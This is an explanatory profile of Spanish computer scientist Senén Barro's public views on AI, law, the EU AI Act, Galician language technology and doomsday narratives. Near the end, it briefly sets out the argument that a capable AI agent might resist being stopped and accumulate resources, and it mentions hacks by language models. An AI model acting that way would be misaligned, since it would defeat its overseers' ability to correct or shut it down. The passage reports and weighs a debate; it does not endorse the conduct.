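# Senén Barro's Public Commentary on Artificial Intelligence and Society

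## Who Senén Barro is and where he speaks about AI

Senén Barro Ameneiro, born in 1962, is a Spanish physicist and computer scientist who regularly writes and speaks about artificial intelligence for a general audience. He is professor of computer science and AI at the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela in Galicia, in north-western Spain. Since 2019 he has been scientific director of CiTIUS, the university's Singular Research Centre in Intelligent Technologies. His public work, mostly in Spanish and Galician, deals with what AI is, which of its risks deserve attention and what the law should do about them.

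### A career at one university

Barro has spent his whole working life at Santiago. CiTIUS's *Curriculum Vitae Senén Barro Ameneiro* (2025) dates his teaching there from January 1986 and his full professorship from June 1995. He founded the university's Intelligent Systems research group in 1990. Biographical notes differ on the field of his doctorate. Real Instituto Elcano's *Senén Barro* lists it as physics, while Fundación Bankinter's *Senén Barro* lists it as computer science, after a first degree in physics.

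He was rector, the head of the university, from 2002 to 2010, and for the last two of those years he was also vice-president of the national conference of rectors. He remained president of RedEmprendia until 2017. This network promoted innovation and new companies at 28 universities in Spain, Portugal and Latin America, and its members included the bank Santander. So he came to the public debate about AI with long experience of running institutions and turning research into businesses, and he writes as much about universities, markets and professions as about algorithms.

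Barro has more than 300 scientific publications. The recent ones deal largely with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data. His subjects include federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and continual learning, where a system keeps learning after people start using it. In 2020 he won the José García Santesmases prize, Spain's national award in computer science. He also chaired the organising committee of the 2020 and 2024 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific meeting in Europe.

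That record is good evidence that Barro knows how the technology works, but it counts for less when he discusses legislation, employment or democracy. He is fairly open about this. In *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* ("What does artificial intelligence ask of the law?", 2025), he writes that he speaks as an AI researcher and cannot claim to represent his colleagues, many of whom reject the legal limits he favours.

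### What he publishes, and in which language

The computer science department's notice for Barro's March 2026 seminar at the University of Porto, DCC's *Can Machines Think?* (2026), credits him with over 500 media articles, covering both science communication and opinion. His newspaper columns are the hardest of these to trace. elDiario.es' *Senén Barro Ameneiro* is his author page at the Spanish online daily. The register of his publications, Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's *Publicaciones de Senen Barro Ameneiro*, lists magazine essays and an interview for 2021 to 2024, but no newspaper pieces.

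In 2024 Barro published two magazine essays on the fear of AI, one in Galician and one in Spanish. "ParanoIA", a pun on the Galician and Spanish initials for artificial intelligence, appeared in the Galician cultural review *Grial*, and "¿Hay que tener miedo a la IA?" ("Should we be afraid of AI?") appeared in the Spanish periodical *Vanguardia Dossier*. In 2022 the Galician monthly *Tempos Novos* interviewed him and took its headline from his remark that surveillance capitalism expresses a new economic order. Surveillance capitalism is the business of making money by recording and predicting what people do, so his remark is directed more at the companies that own the technology than at the technology itself.

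Barro Ameneiro was already writing for general readers by 2000. In *Os computadores do século pasado* (2000), an article on twentieth-century computers for a Galician education journal, he compares the computer with the microscope and the telescope. He argues that the computer is meant to extend the abilities people associate with the brain, as those instruments extend sight. He also draws a parallel with the industrial revolution, whose machines extended physical strength.

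Barro Ameneiro had a longer history of AI to look back on when he wrote *Intelixencia artificial* (2023), an essay in Galician subtitled with the question of whether AI is the electricity of the twenty-first century. Much of that history was disappointing. AI began with optimism, even euphoria, but progress was then slow. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, companies took up expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists. These cut costs and raised productivity in some firms, but results again fell short of expectations. He adds that most current systems no longer work that way. Having watched one wave of enthusiasm end in disappointment, he has some reason to be wary of the next, though the history of expert systems is weak evidence about machines built on a different principle.

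He speaks to very different audiences. The law article grew out of a lecture to Spain's society for legal and political philosophy in March 2024. On 7 November 2025 he spoke at a seminar on AI and ethics in Santiago which, according to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy in a seminar* (2025), drew more than two hundred business leaders, executives and specialists. Less than two weeks later he was on the programme of a symposium of linguists. His talk in October 2026 was for the general public in Pontedeume, a small Galician town, where a local cultural association had invited him to discuss whether machines can think. According to the announcement, Código Cero's *Senén Barro falará hoxe en Pontedeume de IA* (2026), he would analyse what AI can really do and give advice on using it safely and democratically.

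The question in Pontedeume was also the title of his new book. CiTIUS's *"Can machines think?" Senén Barro presents his new essay on artificial intelligence* announced the book's launch at a Santiago bookshop on 4 March 2026. The Porto seminar three weeks later was part of the same round of presentations.

CiTIUS also produces a podcast, *Mentes Singulares* ("Singular Minds"). In an early episode, Barro discussed whether machines can be creative with the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras and the novelist Domingo Villar. The second season opened in June 2025 with a debate on why people care so much about AI. CiTIUS's *'Singular Minds' returns, the podcast that explores the impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes that episode as a meeting of philosophy, religion and science, with the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity as one of the guests and Barro as moderator. As moderator,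 Barro may ask a question to start an argument, and a guest's answer doesn't show what Barro thinks.

Only a few sources show Barro's reasoning at length: the law article, a handful of essays and interviews, and the podcast debate. They make up at most a few per cent of his output, which includes more than 500 media articles, and they tend to be considered pieces rather than quick reactions to the news. A position he repeats in several of them can safely be attributed to him, but he may well have written columns on subjects they don't cover.

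### The posts he holds

Barro chairs the advisory committee of the Ideas Lab set up by the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), the public body in A Coruña that oversees how AI systems in Spain comply with the law. The lab, which Barro says "acts as the intelligence of artificial intelligence itself", has around thirty specialists from universities, public institutions and business. It studies the problems that come with the spread of AI and makes recommendations where the social effects are large. CiTIUS lists among the lab's themes algorithmic bias against women, disinformation, children's safety online and changes in the labour market.

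The launch was in early 2026. Óscar López, the digital minister, announced there that Spain would host the first meeting of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI at the end of April. The UN had created the panel in August 2025.

The lab only advises and does not inspect or fine anyone. Still, Barro argues in public for European regulation and also advises the body that applies it in Spain, so he has a stake in that regulation looking sensible. The post probably did not shape his opinions, since he argued for binding law in a lecture in March 2024, about two years before the lab's launch. More likely, his known views made him a natural choice for the post.

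He is also a founding partner of two companies that grew out of university research: Situm Technologies, which makes indoor positioning systems, and InVerbis Analytics, which analyses how work flows through an organisation. He therefore knows first-hand what rules cost a small firm. When he complains about the market power of the large American technology companies, as he does in the law article, he speaks as a founder of much smaller ones. At the university, he leads a chair in AI for personalised medicine, which is named after the technology company Plexus.

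Research funding is a subtler influence. The European Union co-funds CiTIUS through its regional development programme for Galicia, and much of Barro's research concerns what European policy calls trustworthy AI, meaning systems that are lawful, fair, safe and explainable. CiTIUS's *Proxectos* lists several such projects under his name. XAI4SOC, which ran from 2022 to 2025, applied explainable AI to healthy ageing. CONFIA, on reliable AI, runs until the end of 2027, and HumanAIze, on making language models faithful and transparent, runs until November 2028. Barro tells lawyers that a medical diagnosis system should be able to give reasons for its answers, and that science must therefore study how to make today's opaque systems more transparent, which is work his own centre does. His argument may still be right, but laws requiring explanations also create demand for this kind of research.

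Barro is also a member of the scientific council of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank on international affairs, and of the Royal Galician Academy of Sciences. Neither membership carries the same kind of interest, but they help explain why he so often treats AI as a question of Europe's position between the United States and China, or of Galicia's position within Europe.

### The Nós project and the case for Galician data

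His work on Galician centres on the Nós project ("nós" is Galician for "we"), which CiTIUS runs jointly with the Instituto da Lingua Galega, the university's institute for the Galician language. According to Barro's law article, the project is meant to give Galician the language resources and technologies it lacks. Without them, machines can make only limited use of the language.

The difficulty comes from the way language models learn. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, picks up grammar, idiom and local facts by working through enormous amounts of text and adjusting itself until it can predict how a passage continues. English supplies almost unlimited text, but Galician, with somewhat over two million speakers, supplies very little, so it makes up a tiny share of a general model's training data. Spanish and Portuguese, which are very similar to Galician, make up much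 more. The similarity helps, because much of what a model learns from Portuguese carries over, but it also causes errors, because a model short of Galician examples tends to fill the gap with Spanish or Portuguese words and constructions. Speech is even harder, because a system that transcribes spoken Galician needs many hours of recordings in different accents, matched with accurate text, and a company with customers all over the world has little reason to pay for them.

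Nós collects both text and speech. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and the name of DeepR3.gal, a related CiTIUS project of 2022 and 2023, refers to a cheaper approach of reducing, reusing and recycling large models. Engineers start with a model that already handles other languages and continue training it on Galician, which takes far less data and computing power.

The large commercial models now write Galician too, so a sceptic could ask whether a public project like Nós is still worth its cost. In the abstract of his 2025 talk to the linguists, *A intelixencia artificial tomou a palabra*, Barro says AI handles natural language with enormous quality and coherence, and even some creativity. The better argument for Nós today is probably about control. If the only good Galician systems belong to foreign companies, those companies decide how well the language works, which variety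 of it people hear, and whether a school or a small business can afford it. Open data would also let those companies improve their Galician, so the project could do some good even if nobody used its own models.

Developers often train language models on internet material that is not freely available, or that nobody has expressly authorised them to use. Barro names this as one of the Nós project's greatest worries. To keep its collections of text and speech within the law, the team works closely with legal scholars at the universities of Santiago and Valencia. He does not say what they decided or which texts they had to leave out, so he describes an intention and a way of working more than a tested result. Still, he accepts for his own project a constraint that he wants others to accept, even though excluding texts is a serious loss for a small language that has few to begin with.

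### The AI Act in outline

When Barro talks about law, he most often has in mind the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act attaches duties to uses of AI, and the duties grow with the risk. It bans some practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them serious harm, or collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, decide who gets credit or act as safety components in medical devices, but their makers must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure that a person can supervise the system. People should also know when they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, must disclose that it is artificial. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry few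 or no new duties. General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act gives their makers separate duties, which include documenting the model, adopting a policy for respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The Act exempts military and national security uses, as well as systems that serve only scientific research. The research exemption covers much of what Barro's colleagues do, and he broadly supports it.

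## Can machines think? Barro's account of what AI is

Barro's latest work on the nature of AI is a book he launched in Santiago in March 2026, which CiTIUS calls *Can Machines Think?* in English. He probably wrote it in Galician as *Poden pensar as máquinas?*, the title Código Cero gives for his October talk in Pontedeume. Alvarellos Editora, based in Santiago, probably published it, since CiTIUS listed the publisher's head, Henrique Alvarellos, among the speakers at the launch.

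The title repeats the question with which the British mathematician Alan Turing opened a famous 1950 paper. Turing thought the words "machine" and "think" were too vague to settle anything, so he proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person when answering in writing. In the book, Barro asks what AI really is and how it emerged, how brains and computers are alike and different, and how far machines can go in learning and making decisions. For the Porto seminar, DCC also listed the questions of whether AI is truly intelligent and whether machines will reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans.

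The public descriptions of the book and the talks include these questions but not Barro's answers, and the title doesn't show whether he would say yes. His views on what AI is have to come from his other texts, especially the law article, where he defines the term.

### A definition that turns on "and/or"

Barro Ameneiro tells the lawyers that AI researchers have no full or final definition of their field, and that for most of its history they did not try very hard to find one. He offers his own definition to draw attention to what matters most in a system. He considers a system to have some degree of artificial intelligence when it shows significant autonomy and rich behaviour in complex, changing domains, can learn from its experience "and/or" is highly competent at solving problems in specialised fields of human knowledge.

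An ordinary thermostat meets none of the criteria. It acts without supervision, but it responds to only one temperature reading and can only switch the heating on or off. It doesn't learn, and its task requires no expertise.

Expert systems of the 1980s are harder to classify. XCON, for example, used thousands of rules written by people to work out which components a customer's order needed at the American manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. It did this very well, but it did not learn from the orders it processed, and it had little autonomy because it only returned a list of parts when given an order. It qualifies as AI only if specialist competence is enough by itself.

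The sentence can be read in two ways. If the "and/or" covers the whole list, any one of the three properties is enough, and XCON has some AI. If autonomy is always necessary and only learning and competence are alternatives, XCON has none. Barro must intend the looser reading, because in his 2023 essay on AI and electricity he treats expert systems as part of AI's history and says only that most of today's AI no longer works that way.

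That reading also covers some simple devices and programs. A thermostat that learns when a family usually comes home counts as AI because it learns. A program that applies the tax code without error arguably counts because it is competent, although most people would call it ordinary software. Barro's phrase "some degree" reduces the problem, since he can say that such a thermostat has very little AI, but the phrase doesn't set a minimum.

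A large language model easily meets the test of competence. Whether it learns from its experience is less clear. Training adjusts the model to fit text that people wrote, which may or may not count as its own experience. After release, its developers usually keep its internal settings fixed, so conversations don't change them. The model has little autonomy when it answers a single question, but much more when engineers let it plan a task, run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours. A definition by degrees handles these differences better than one that has to sort every system into AI or not AI.

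All three properties concern what a system does or how well it does it. None is defined in terms of thought or understanding, so showing that a machine has all three to a high degree would not answer the question in the book's title. Barro similarly says the field's founders supposed that computers could simulate learning and intelligence. Philosophers still disagree about whether a simulation of thinking is itself thinking.

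### The official definitions, and a superseded text

Barro compares his definition with three official ones. A group of experts advising the European Commission defined AI in 2018 as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals. Unlike Barro's definition, this one is nearly circular, because it explains artificial intelligence in terms of intelligent behaviour.

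The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. It now describes a machine-based system that infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. Barro finds this "not especially apt" but gives no reason. He also says that it highlights the ability of AI systems to adapt and to vary in autonomy after deployment. The OECD says only that AI systems differ in how autonomous and adaptive they are, so a system that never changes after release can still be AI.

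A more serious problem is that Barro attributes to the AI Act a definition that is not in the final text. In his version, a system operates with "elements of autonomy" and infers how to reach given objectives by techniques based on machine learning or on logic and knowledge. That wording comes from the negotiating position adopted in December 2022 by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. The final Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, and it gives the same examples of outputs as the OECD text. Parliament voted for the final version on 13 March 2024, eight days before the conference at which Barro spoke. He also had time to correct the published article, since it cites a newspaper report from 30 April.

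The mistake matters because Barro says that this definition will determine where the Act applies. *Síntesis práctica del Reglamento de Inteligencia artificial* (2025), an article in the Spanish journal *Derecom*, lists clear definitions among its five key points about the Act and says that compliance depends on them. A company that relied on Barro's quotation would check its product against a test that is not in the law.

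Barro's judgment that the Act's definition is no better than the others therefore applies to a draft that never became law. The final article closely follows the OECD's definition, which he also dislikes, so his objection applies almost equally to that article, though he gives no reason for it. The final text should please him more than the draft in one respect. He argues that law should regulate uses and leave technical means alone, and the negotiators moved the list of techniques out of the article and into the preamble, which also says that the definition should not cover software that only executes rules written by people.

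The Act and Barro's looser reading would probably both exclude the thermostat and include the other two test cases, the language model and the expert system. The Act covers the expert system because the preamble counts inference from encoded knowledge. They disagree about systems that work badly. An expert system that scores loan applicants, but neither learns nor shows much competence, has little or no AI by Barro's definition. The Act would still cover it, and rightly, since a bad credit system can do more harm than a good one. Barro's definition helps explain to the public what is impressive about AI, but it would be a poor threshold for a regulator to use.

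### Electricity and a boom that researchers missed

The 2023 essay introduced a series of public lectures organised by the Royal Galician Academy of Sciences. Its title comes from a comparison by Andrew Ng, a machine-learning specialist at Stanford University, who said he could hardly imagine an industry AI would not transform, just as electricity had transformed almost everything a century before. Barro Ameneiro calls the comparison perhaps exaggerated, but he largely withdraws this reservation by saying that AI is on the way to becoming one of the most transformative technologies for the economy and society, if not the most transformative.

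The later law article goes further, calling AI already the most transformative technology people have ever invented, apart from language. That ranks AI above electricity, though in 2023 he had found even comparing the two a little too strong. He doesn't explain the change. The spread of systems like ChatGPT in the meantime may account for it, but how transformative a technology is depends on how it changes ordinary life over decades, and he couldn't have had that evidence when he wrote either text.

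His explanation of the boom is more useful than the comparison. People usually credit new learning algorithms, enormous computing power and plentiful data. Barro adds investment, mainly by very large companies, and thinks that without it the field would be almost where it was ten years earlier. He recognises that companies invested only once they could clearly see how to profit from AI, so investment was partly an effect of technical progress as well as a cause. Still, his point helps explain why a few companies now lead a field that universities once led.

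In the essay, Barro recalls AI's early disappointments, but a page later he repeats without comment an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could add between 2.6 and 4.4 trillion dollars a year to the world economy. The disappointments he describes are a good reason to treat such forecasts with caution.

Barro is more candid about forecasting in the law article. He writes that the boom in generative AI was unimaginable a few years earlier, and that not even researchers in the field could anticipate it. He introduces this point by comparing two computer chips. Intel's 4004, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, while the newest Nvidia chip had 200 billion. If a footstep had grown by the same factor, he says, one step would now go twice around the world.

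The comparison shows how fast the hardware grew, but it is a poor example of an unforeseen advance. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Doubling 2,300 transistors at that rate from 1971 to 2024 gives roughly 220 billion, very close to the number Barro quotes. Engineers could foresee such chips half a century ahead, but not what language models would do with them.

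Even there, "not even researchers" is a little too sweeping. In 2020 a group at OpenAI published measurements showing that language models got steadily better at predicting text as their size, data and computing power increased. Some people therefore had good reason to expect better models. Barro's admission still holds in that they could not predict from those measurements which abilities would appear, or that hundreds of millions of people would soon be using the models. His admission should also lower confidence in any researcher's claims, including his own, about what machines will never do.

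### Machines that handle language

Barro thinks AI has been most surprising in its use of language. His November 2025 talk to the linguists was titled "A intelixencia artificial tomou a palabra", which uses a Galician expression for taking the floor at a meeting. In it he set out to explain how AI reached its present command of natural language, covering the history of language processing and the recent models, and to consider the cultural, social and economic consequences. The law article makes the stronger claim that in some tasks these machines already handle language as well as people do, or better, and that this is only the beginning.

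Barro uses the word "handle" in both texts. It is a good choice because it describes performance, and good performance doesn't settle whether a machine understands what it writes. The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could follow a sufficiently detailed rulebook to produce correct Chinese answers without understanding them. Many critics replied that the whole system of person and rulebook would understand Chinese. Barro's claim about language is compatible with either view.

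In the 2023 essay, Barro says that learning makes a system much easier to design, but that the necessary data may be hard to get and the finished system may be unable to explain its decisions. By late 2026, language models readily produce a fluent explanation of any answer they give, but that explanation is more text from the same process and may not match the computation that led to the answer. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis may be worse off with a plausible but false reason than with none.

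### Who asks the questions

The limit of machines that Barro raises most often is in asking questions. In the article based on his March 2024 lecture, he writes that machines give ever more and better answers, while people still ask the questions, "or at least" the most relevant ones. He repeated the point for the Porto seminar in March 2026, saying that asking questions, particularly the most fundamental ones, is still up to people.

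The first half of the claim has held up well. In July 2024, four months after the lecture, AI systems from Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving four of the six problems. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score. In both years, however, human mathematicians had written the problems.

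How long the claim will hold depends on what Barro means by it. If he means that machines can't come up with important questions, he is making a prediction about ability, and his use of "still" suggests he knows it could stop being true. He may instead mean that people decide which questions are relevant because the answers matter to their lives. No improvement in machines would refute that, but it also has no bearing on whether they can think.

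### Consciousness, some day

Barro comes closest to discussing a machine's inner life in a short passage of the law article, where he says lawyers should face the possibility that AI systems will one day acquire some kind of consciousness. He describes this possibility as "creo que cierta", meaning that he believes it is real, not that machine consciousness is certain. He thinks it is too early to regulate, because one does not regulate science fiction, but he wants lawyers to begin thinking about it, however abstractly.

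Barro doesn't say what kind of consciousness he has in mind or why he thinks a machine could have it. In the usual philosophical sense, a being is conscious if it has subjective experiences. His definition of AI doesn't require these, so by that definition a system could be highly intelligent and feel nothing. Researchers can't find out whether a system is conscious by asking it, since a model trained on human writing can produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any.

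There is a good case for starting early, because laws take years to write and courts would have no settled principles if the question arose suddenly. But early thinking can also go wrong. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and the Commission did not take it up. The proposal concerned liability, not consciousness, but the episode supports Barro's preference for thinking before legislating.

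It is hard to tell when "not yet" will stop being true, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Barro doesn't say what evidence would make it a subject for law rather than science fiction.

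## Should people fear AI? Barro on doom, hype and present harms

Barro wants lawyers to start thinking about conscious machines, but he has much less patience with people who predict that machines will wipe out humanity. Both of his 2024 magazine essays took up the fear of AI. "¿Hay que tener miedo a la IA?" is subtitled "the risks we face" in the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela register, so he evidently thinks some risks are real. The title of the other essay, "ParanoIA", suggests unfounded fear. Neither title shows how he ranks the risks. His reasoning is easier to follow in the law article and in his comments to journalists in September 2026, when human extinction was in the news.

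### Doom, miracle cures and real experts

Barro Ameneiro tells the lawyers that AI's constant presence in the media, at events and on social networks has produced a crowd of "supposed gurus" who he thinks lack rigour. Some specialise in apocalyptic speeches that always end with a superintelligence annihilating humanity. Others indulge in wishful thinking and expect AI to solve every human problem, including death.

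Barro describes both kinds of guru as certain of the outcome. His criticism of that certainty is fair, since nobody can know where a technology that surprised its own researchers will lead. But it doesn't apply to people who think a catastrophe is possible but not inevitable. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty, for example, may still reasonably want governments to act.

His remedy is for real experts, each from their own profession, to tell the public "the truth of things" simply but rigorously. He says that the more noise there is, the louder and more clearly they have to speak, patiently but forcefully. He asks this of lawyers as well as computer scientists, because people who don't know their rights can't defend them. He thinks a badly informed society is even worse off than an uninformed one. He has done this work himself in hundreds of articles and in the talk in Pontedeume.

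He doesn't explain how the public should tell a real expert from a supposed one. Scientific credentials, the obvious test, wouldn't separate them, because some of the best-known people who warn of extinction have strong ones. Real experts also make mistakes. In a footnote to the same passage, Barro says a 2023 Ipsos survey found that the number of people who expect AI to affect their lives drastically within three to five years had grown by more than 60 per cent. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, which he cites elsewhere in the article, reports a rise from 60 to 66 per cent of respondents. The slip is small, but it makes the change in public opinion look about six times as large as it was.

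### Companies, fakes and weapons

Barro spreads his own list of harms over several pages of the law article and doesn't rank them. His fullest argument is about the power of the large technology companies, particularly the American ones. He says they control the markets and, through their research, also decide what AI is and will become. He argues that what people consume in the future, and much of how they live, will depend on what these companies research now, and that the companies don't aim to serve the common good. He also fears that a few dominant firms could stifle innovation and narrow the range of ideas in the field.

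The figures on research support him. The 2024 AI Index counted 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and only 15 from universities. American institutions produced 61 of that year's notable models, compared with 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. The emphasis on the United States is slightly dated, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. This new competition for American companies did not give universities or the public more say.

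He had already made a related complaint in 2022, when he spoke to *Tempos Novos* about surveillance capitalism and a new economic order. His remark closely follows the definition by Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who made the term famous.

Other harms come from people who misuse the technology. Barro mentions that impersonation is getting easier and that people could alter critical information, such as a patient's medical history. Impersonation was already costly when he gave his lecture. Early in 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee had paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call with faked colleagues. Tampering with medical records could be more dangerous, because a doctor may not learn of a deleted allergy until the patient reacts to a drug.

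He names autonomous weapons, the cognitive manipulation of behaviour and false news as problems that need international agreement. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The EU's AI Act, which he defends, does not cover them because it exempts military uses. He says false news can undermine even democracies. The evidence so far that AI has made this much worse is weak. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than one per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around the major elections of 2024. Meta has an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but the figure is a reason to treat his warning as a possibility.

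In the article, Barro wants AI researchers to consider how society should distribute employment and measure productivity. He also says that universities should review everything they teach, because machines keep taking over tasks that only people used to do. He doesn't forecast how many jobs will be lost. That is probably wise after a boom he admits he didn't foresee, though it also makes his views hard to disprove.

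### A philosopher, an archbishop and a computer scientist

The June 2025 podcast debate gives a more personal version of the list. CiTIUS's *Why do we care so much about AI?* introduces the episode with a Vatican document, *Antiqua et nova*, which warns that people could become slaves of their own creation. It also quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that creating AI could be humanity's greatest achievement, and its last if people fail to avoid the risks. Hawking published that warning in 2014 with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, whom Barro could hardly call a supposed guru, since Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

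Innerarity, who studies democracy, answered that AI raises "fascinating enigmas" because it calls into question central ideas about intelligence and equality. He stressed how people and machines can complement each other, and rejected both alarm and the belief that technology determines what happens to society. Archbishop Francisco José Prieto of Santiago said the ethical question is still about the person. He expects results that nobody wanted if people stop being the protagonists, with their own freedom, creativity and responsibility.

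Barro moderated but also gave his own answer. CiTIUS reports that he warned of misinformation, growing inequality and "cognitive delegation", and said the public debate often ignores these risks. By cognitive delegation he means that people may hand their most distinctive abilities to machines without noticing, and so lose them. Archbishop Prieto's worry is similar, but concerns freedom and responsibility rather than abilities.

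Some experimental evidence supports him here. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the lower exam scores. So delegation can weaken a skill, at least over a few lessons, but the design of the tool matters a great deal. The pupils were still learning, so the result is weaker evidence about adults who delegate something they can already do.

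### Which risks reached the newspapers

Barro's complaint about apocalyptic noise can be compared with what the Spanish press printed. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias, Forja-Pena and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,705 texts that mentioned AI in six national news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023, the first year of ChatGPT. The outlets ranged from centre-left to centre-right and included *El País*, *El Mundo* and elDiario.es. The researchers searched the texts for the Spanish word for "risk", removed passages on unrelated subjects such as venture capital, and found 547 statements that identified who or what was in danger. They sorted these by what was at risk and by the kind of person speaking.

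Civilisation and humanity had the most statements, with 152, followed by individuals with 145, the economy with 98 and institutions with 47. The press therefore did give a lot of space to the largest dangers, as Barro says, but nearly three-quarters of the statements were about something else. The civilisation and humanity category also includes severe damage short of extinction. The search used a single word, so it missed warnings that used "danger" or "threat" instead.

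The media, regulators and companies did most of the talking, while civil society had little voice. García-Orosa and colleagues suggest that some technology executives may have amplified distant existential risks out of self-interest, drawing attention away from immediate harms and making stricter regulation harder. They are right to say "may", since counting statements can't reveal a motive. They add that talk of AI as an abstract, uncontrollable force hides the responsibility of the people who build it. Academics also raised the alarm. One of the paper's examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, who said AI might become the greatest existential risk. Other speakers played the risks down and tried to discredit those who warned of them.

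Barro discredits people who warn about AI when he speaks of "supposed gurus", but he himself warns about corporate power, disinformation and inequality.

### The dispute of September 2026

Three years later the same argument returned more forcefully. The Spanish technology blogger Enrique Dans recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself. El Plural's *El apocalíptico mensaje de un ex investigador de OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) took its headline from his warning that AI could kill everyone, and reported his fear that the race would outpace the safety measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace, as did the heads of other leading companies.

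Many Spanish commentators were suspicious. Alcolea (2026), in *Las big tech de la IA dicen que hay que frenar*, suggested that what the companies really needed was oxygen. Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for AI, wrote in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo* (2026) that the industry had known its own risks for years while avoiding supervision. Her criticism assumes that the risks are real and the admission late, whereas Alcolea's casts doubt on the admission itself. Amparo Alonso, an AI professor in A Coruña, pointed out in El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) that this was not the first such alarm. She wanted society to decide soon what kind of AI it wants, and not to leave the decision to the technology companies.

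Barro, Ramón López de Mántaras and Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, briefed journalists on Friday 18 September. SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus ‘superpoderes’ y el relato apocalíptico* (2026) quotes Barro as saying that, as of today, there is no basis for claiming "that we are at the gates of an existential risk". He immediately added that AI had become competent and autonomous enough for people to worry about cybersecurity and the lack of a "marco de control", a framework of control. The English version, SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), translates this as "the lack of a regulatory framework", which makes him seem to forget the AI Act. But his Spanish phrase can also cover technical safeguards and the means to enforce an existing law.

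He compared the AI companies to carmakers who care only about engine power and neglect roads, signs and the education of drivers and pedestrians. This is close to Coxon's complaint that the AI race is outpacing safety. The two men seem to disagree mainly about how much harm AI could do. The comparison favours Barro's milder view. Car accidents are local and frequent, so engineers and lawmakers can learn from each one, but they would get no second attempt with AI if Coxon is right about the danger.

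In his sharpest remark, Barro told the journalists that the companies leading AI are getting out of hand, not AI itself, despite what people say. The law article had described those companies as a threat to competition and to the variety of research. By 2026 he was saying that society was failing to control them.

López de Mántaras said the warnings contained marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility, but Barro's quoted words don't go that far. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, which probably covers the same briefing, says three Spanish experts called talk of extinction a smokescreen. They also wanted recent hacks by language models treated as "cybercrimes", with direct legal liability for the developers.

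### When the warning comes from inside the field

An argument against gurus doesn't answer Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies today's AI. *La inteligencia que inquieta*, a Spanish-language essay on recent interviews with both men, stresses that they are architects of the technology rather than outside critics. Other AI researchers also see a risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was five per cent. These estimates are guesses that vary with the wording of the question, but they come from members of Barro's own profession.

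Commercial motives explain only some of the warnings. A chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful may be advertising it or may want rivals to slow down, though a warning that serves his interests can still be true. Such motives are a poor explanation for the warnings from Coxon, who gave up his job, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

The argument behind the warnings starts with the agents that companies are building, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. An agent will usually do better at almost any goal if it keeps running and gains more resources, so a sufficiently capable one may resist people who try to stop it, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious. If it is also more capable than they are, it may succeed. Critics can reply that developers may learn to train this tendency away or contain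 it, and that the argument doesn't show when such agents would exist.

Barro's response to the September warnings is mostly about timing. His "as of today" claim may be correct without refuting the argument, because Coxon was talking about the rest of the decade. In the remarks SMC España quotes, Barro doesn't say why a highly capable agent would remain under control or what evidence would change his mind.

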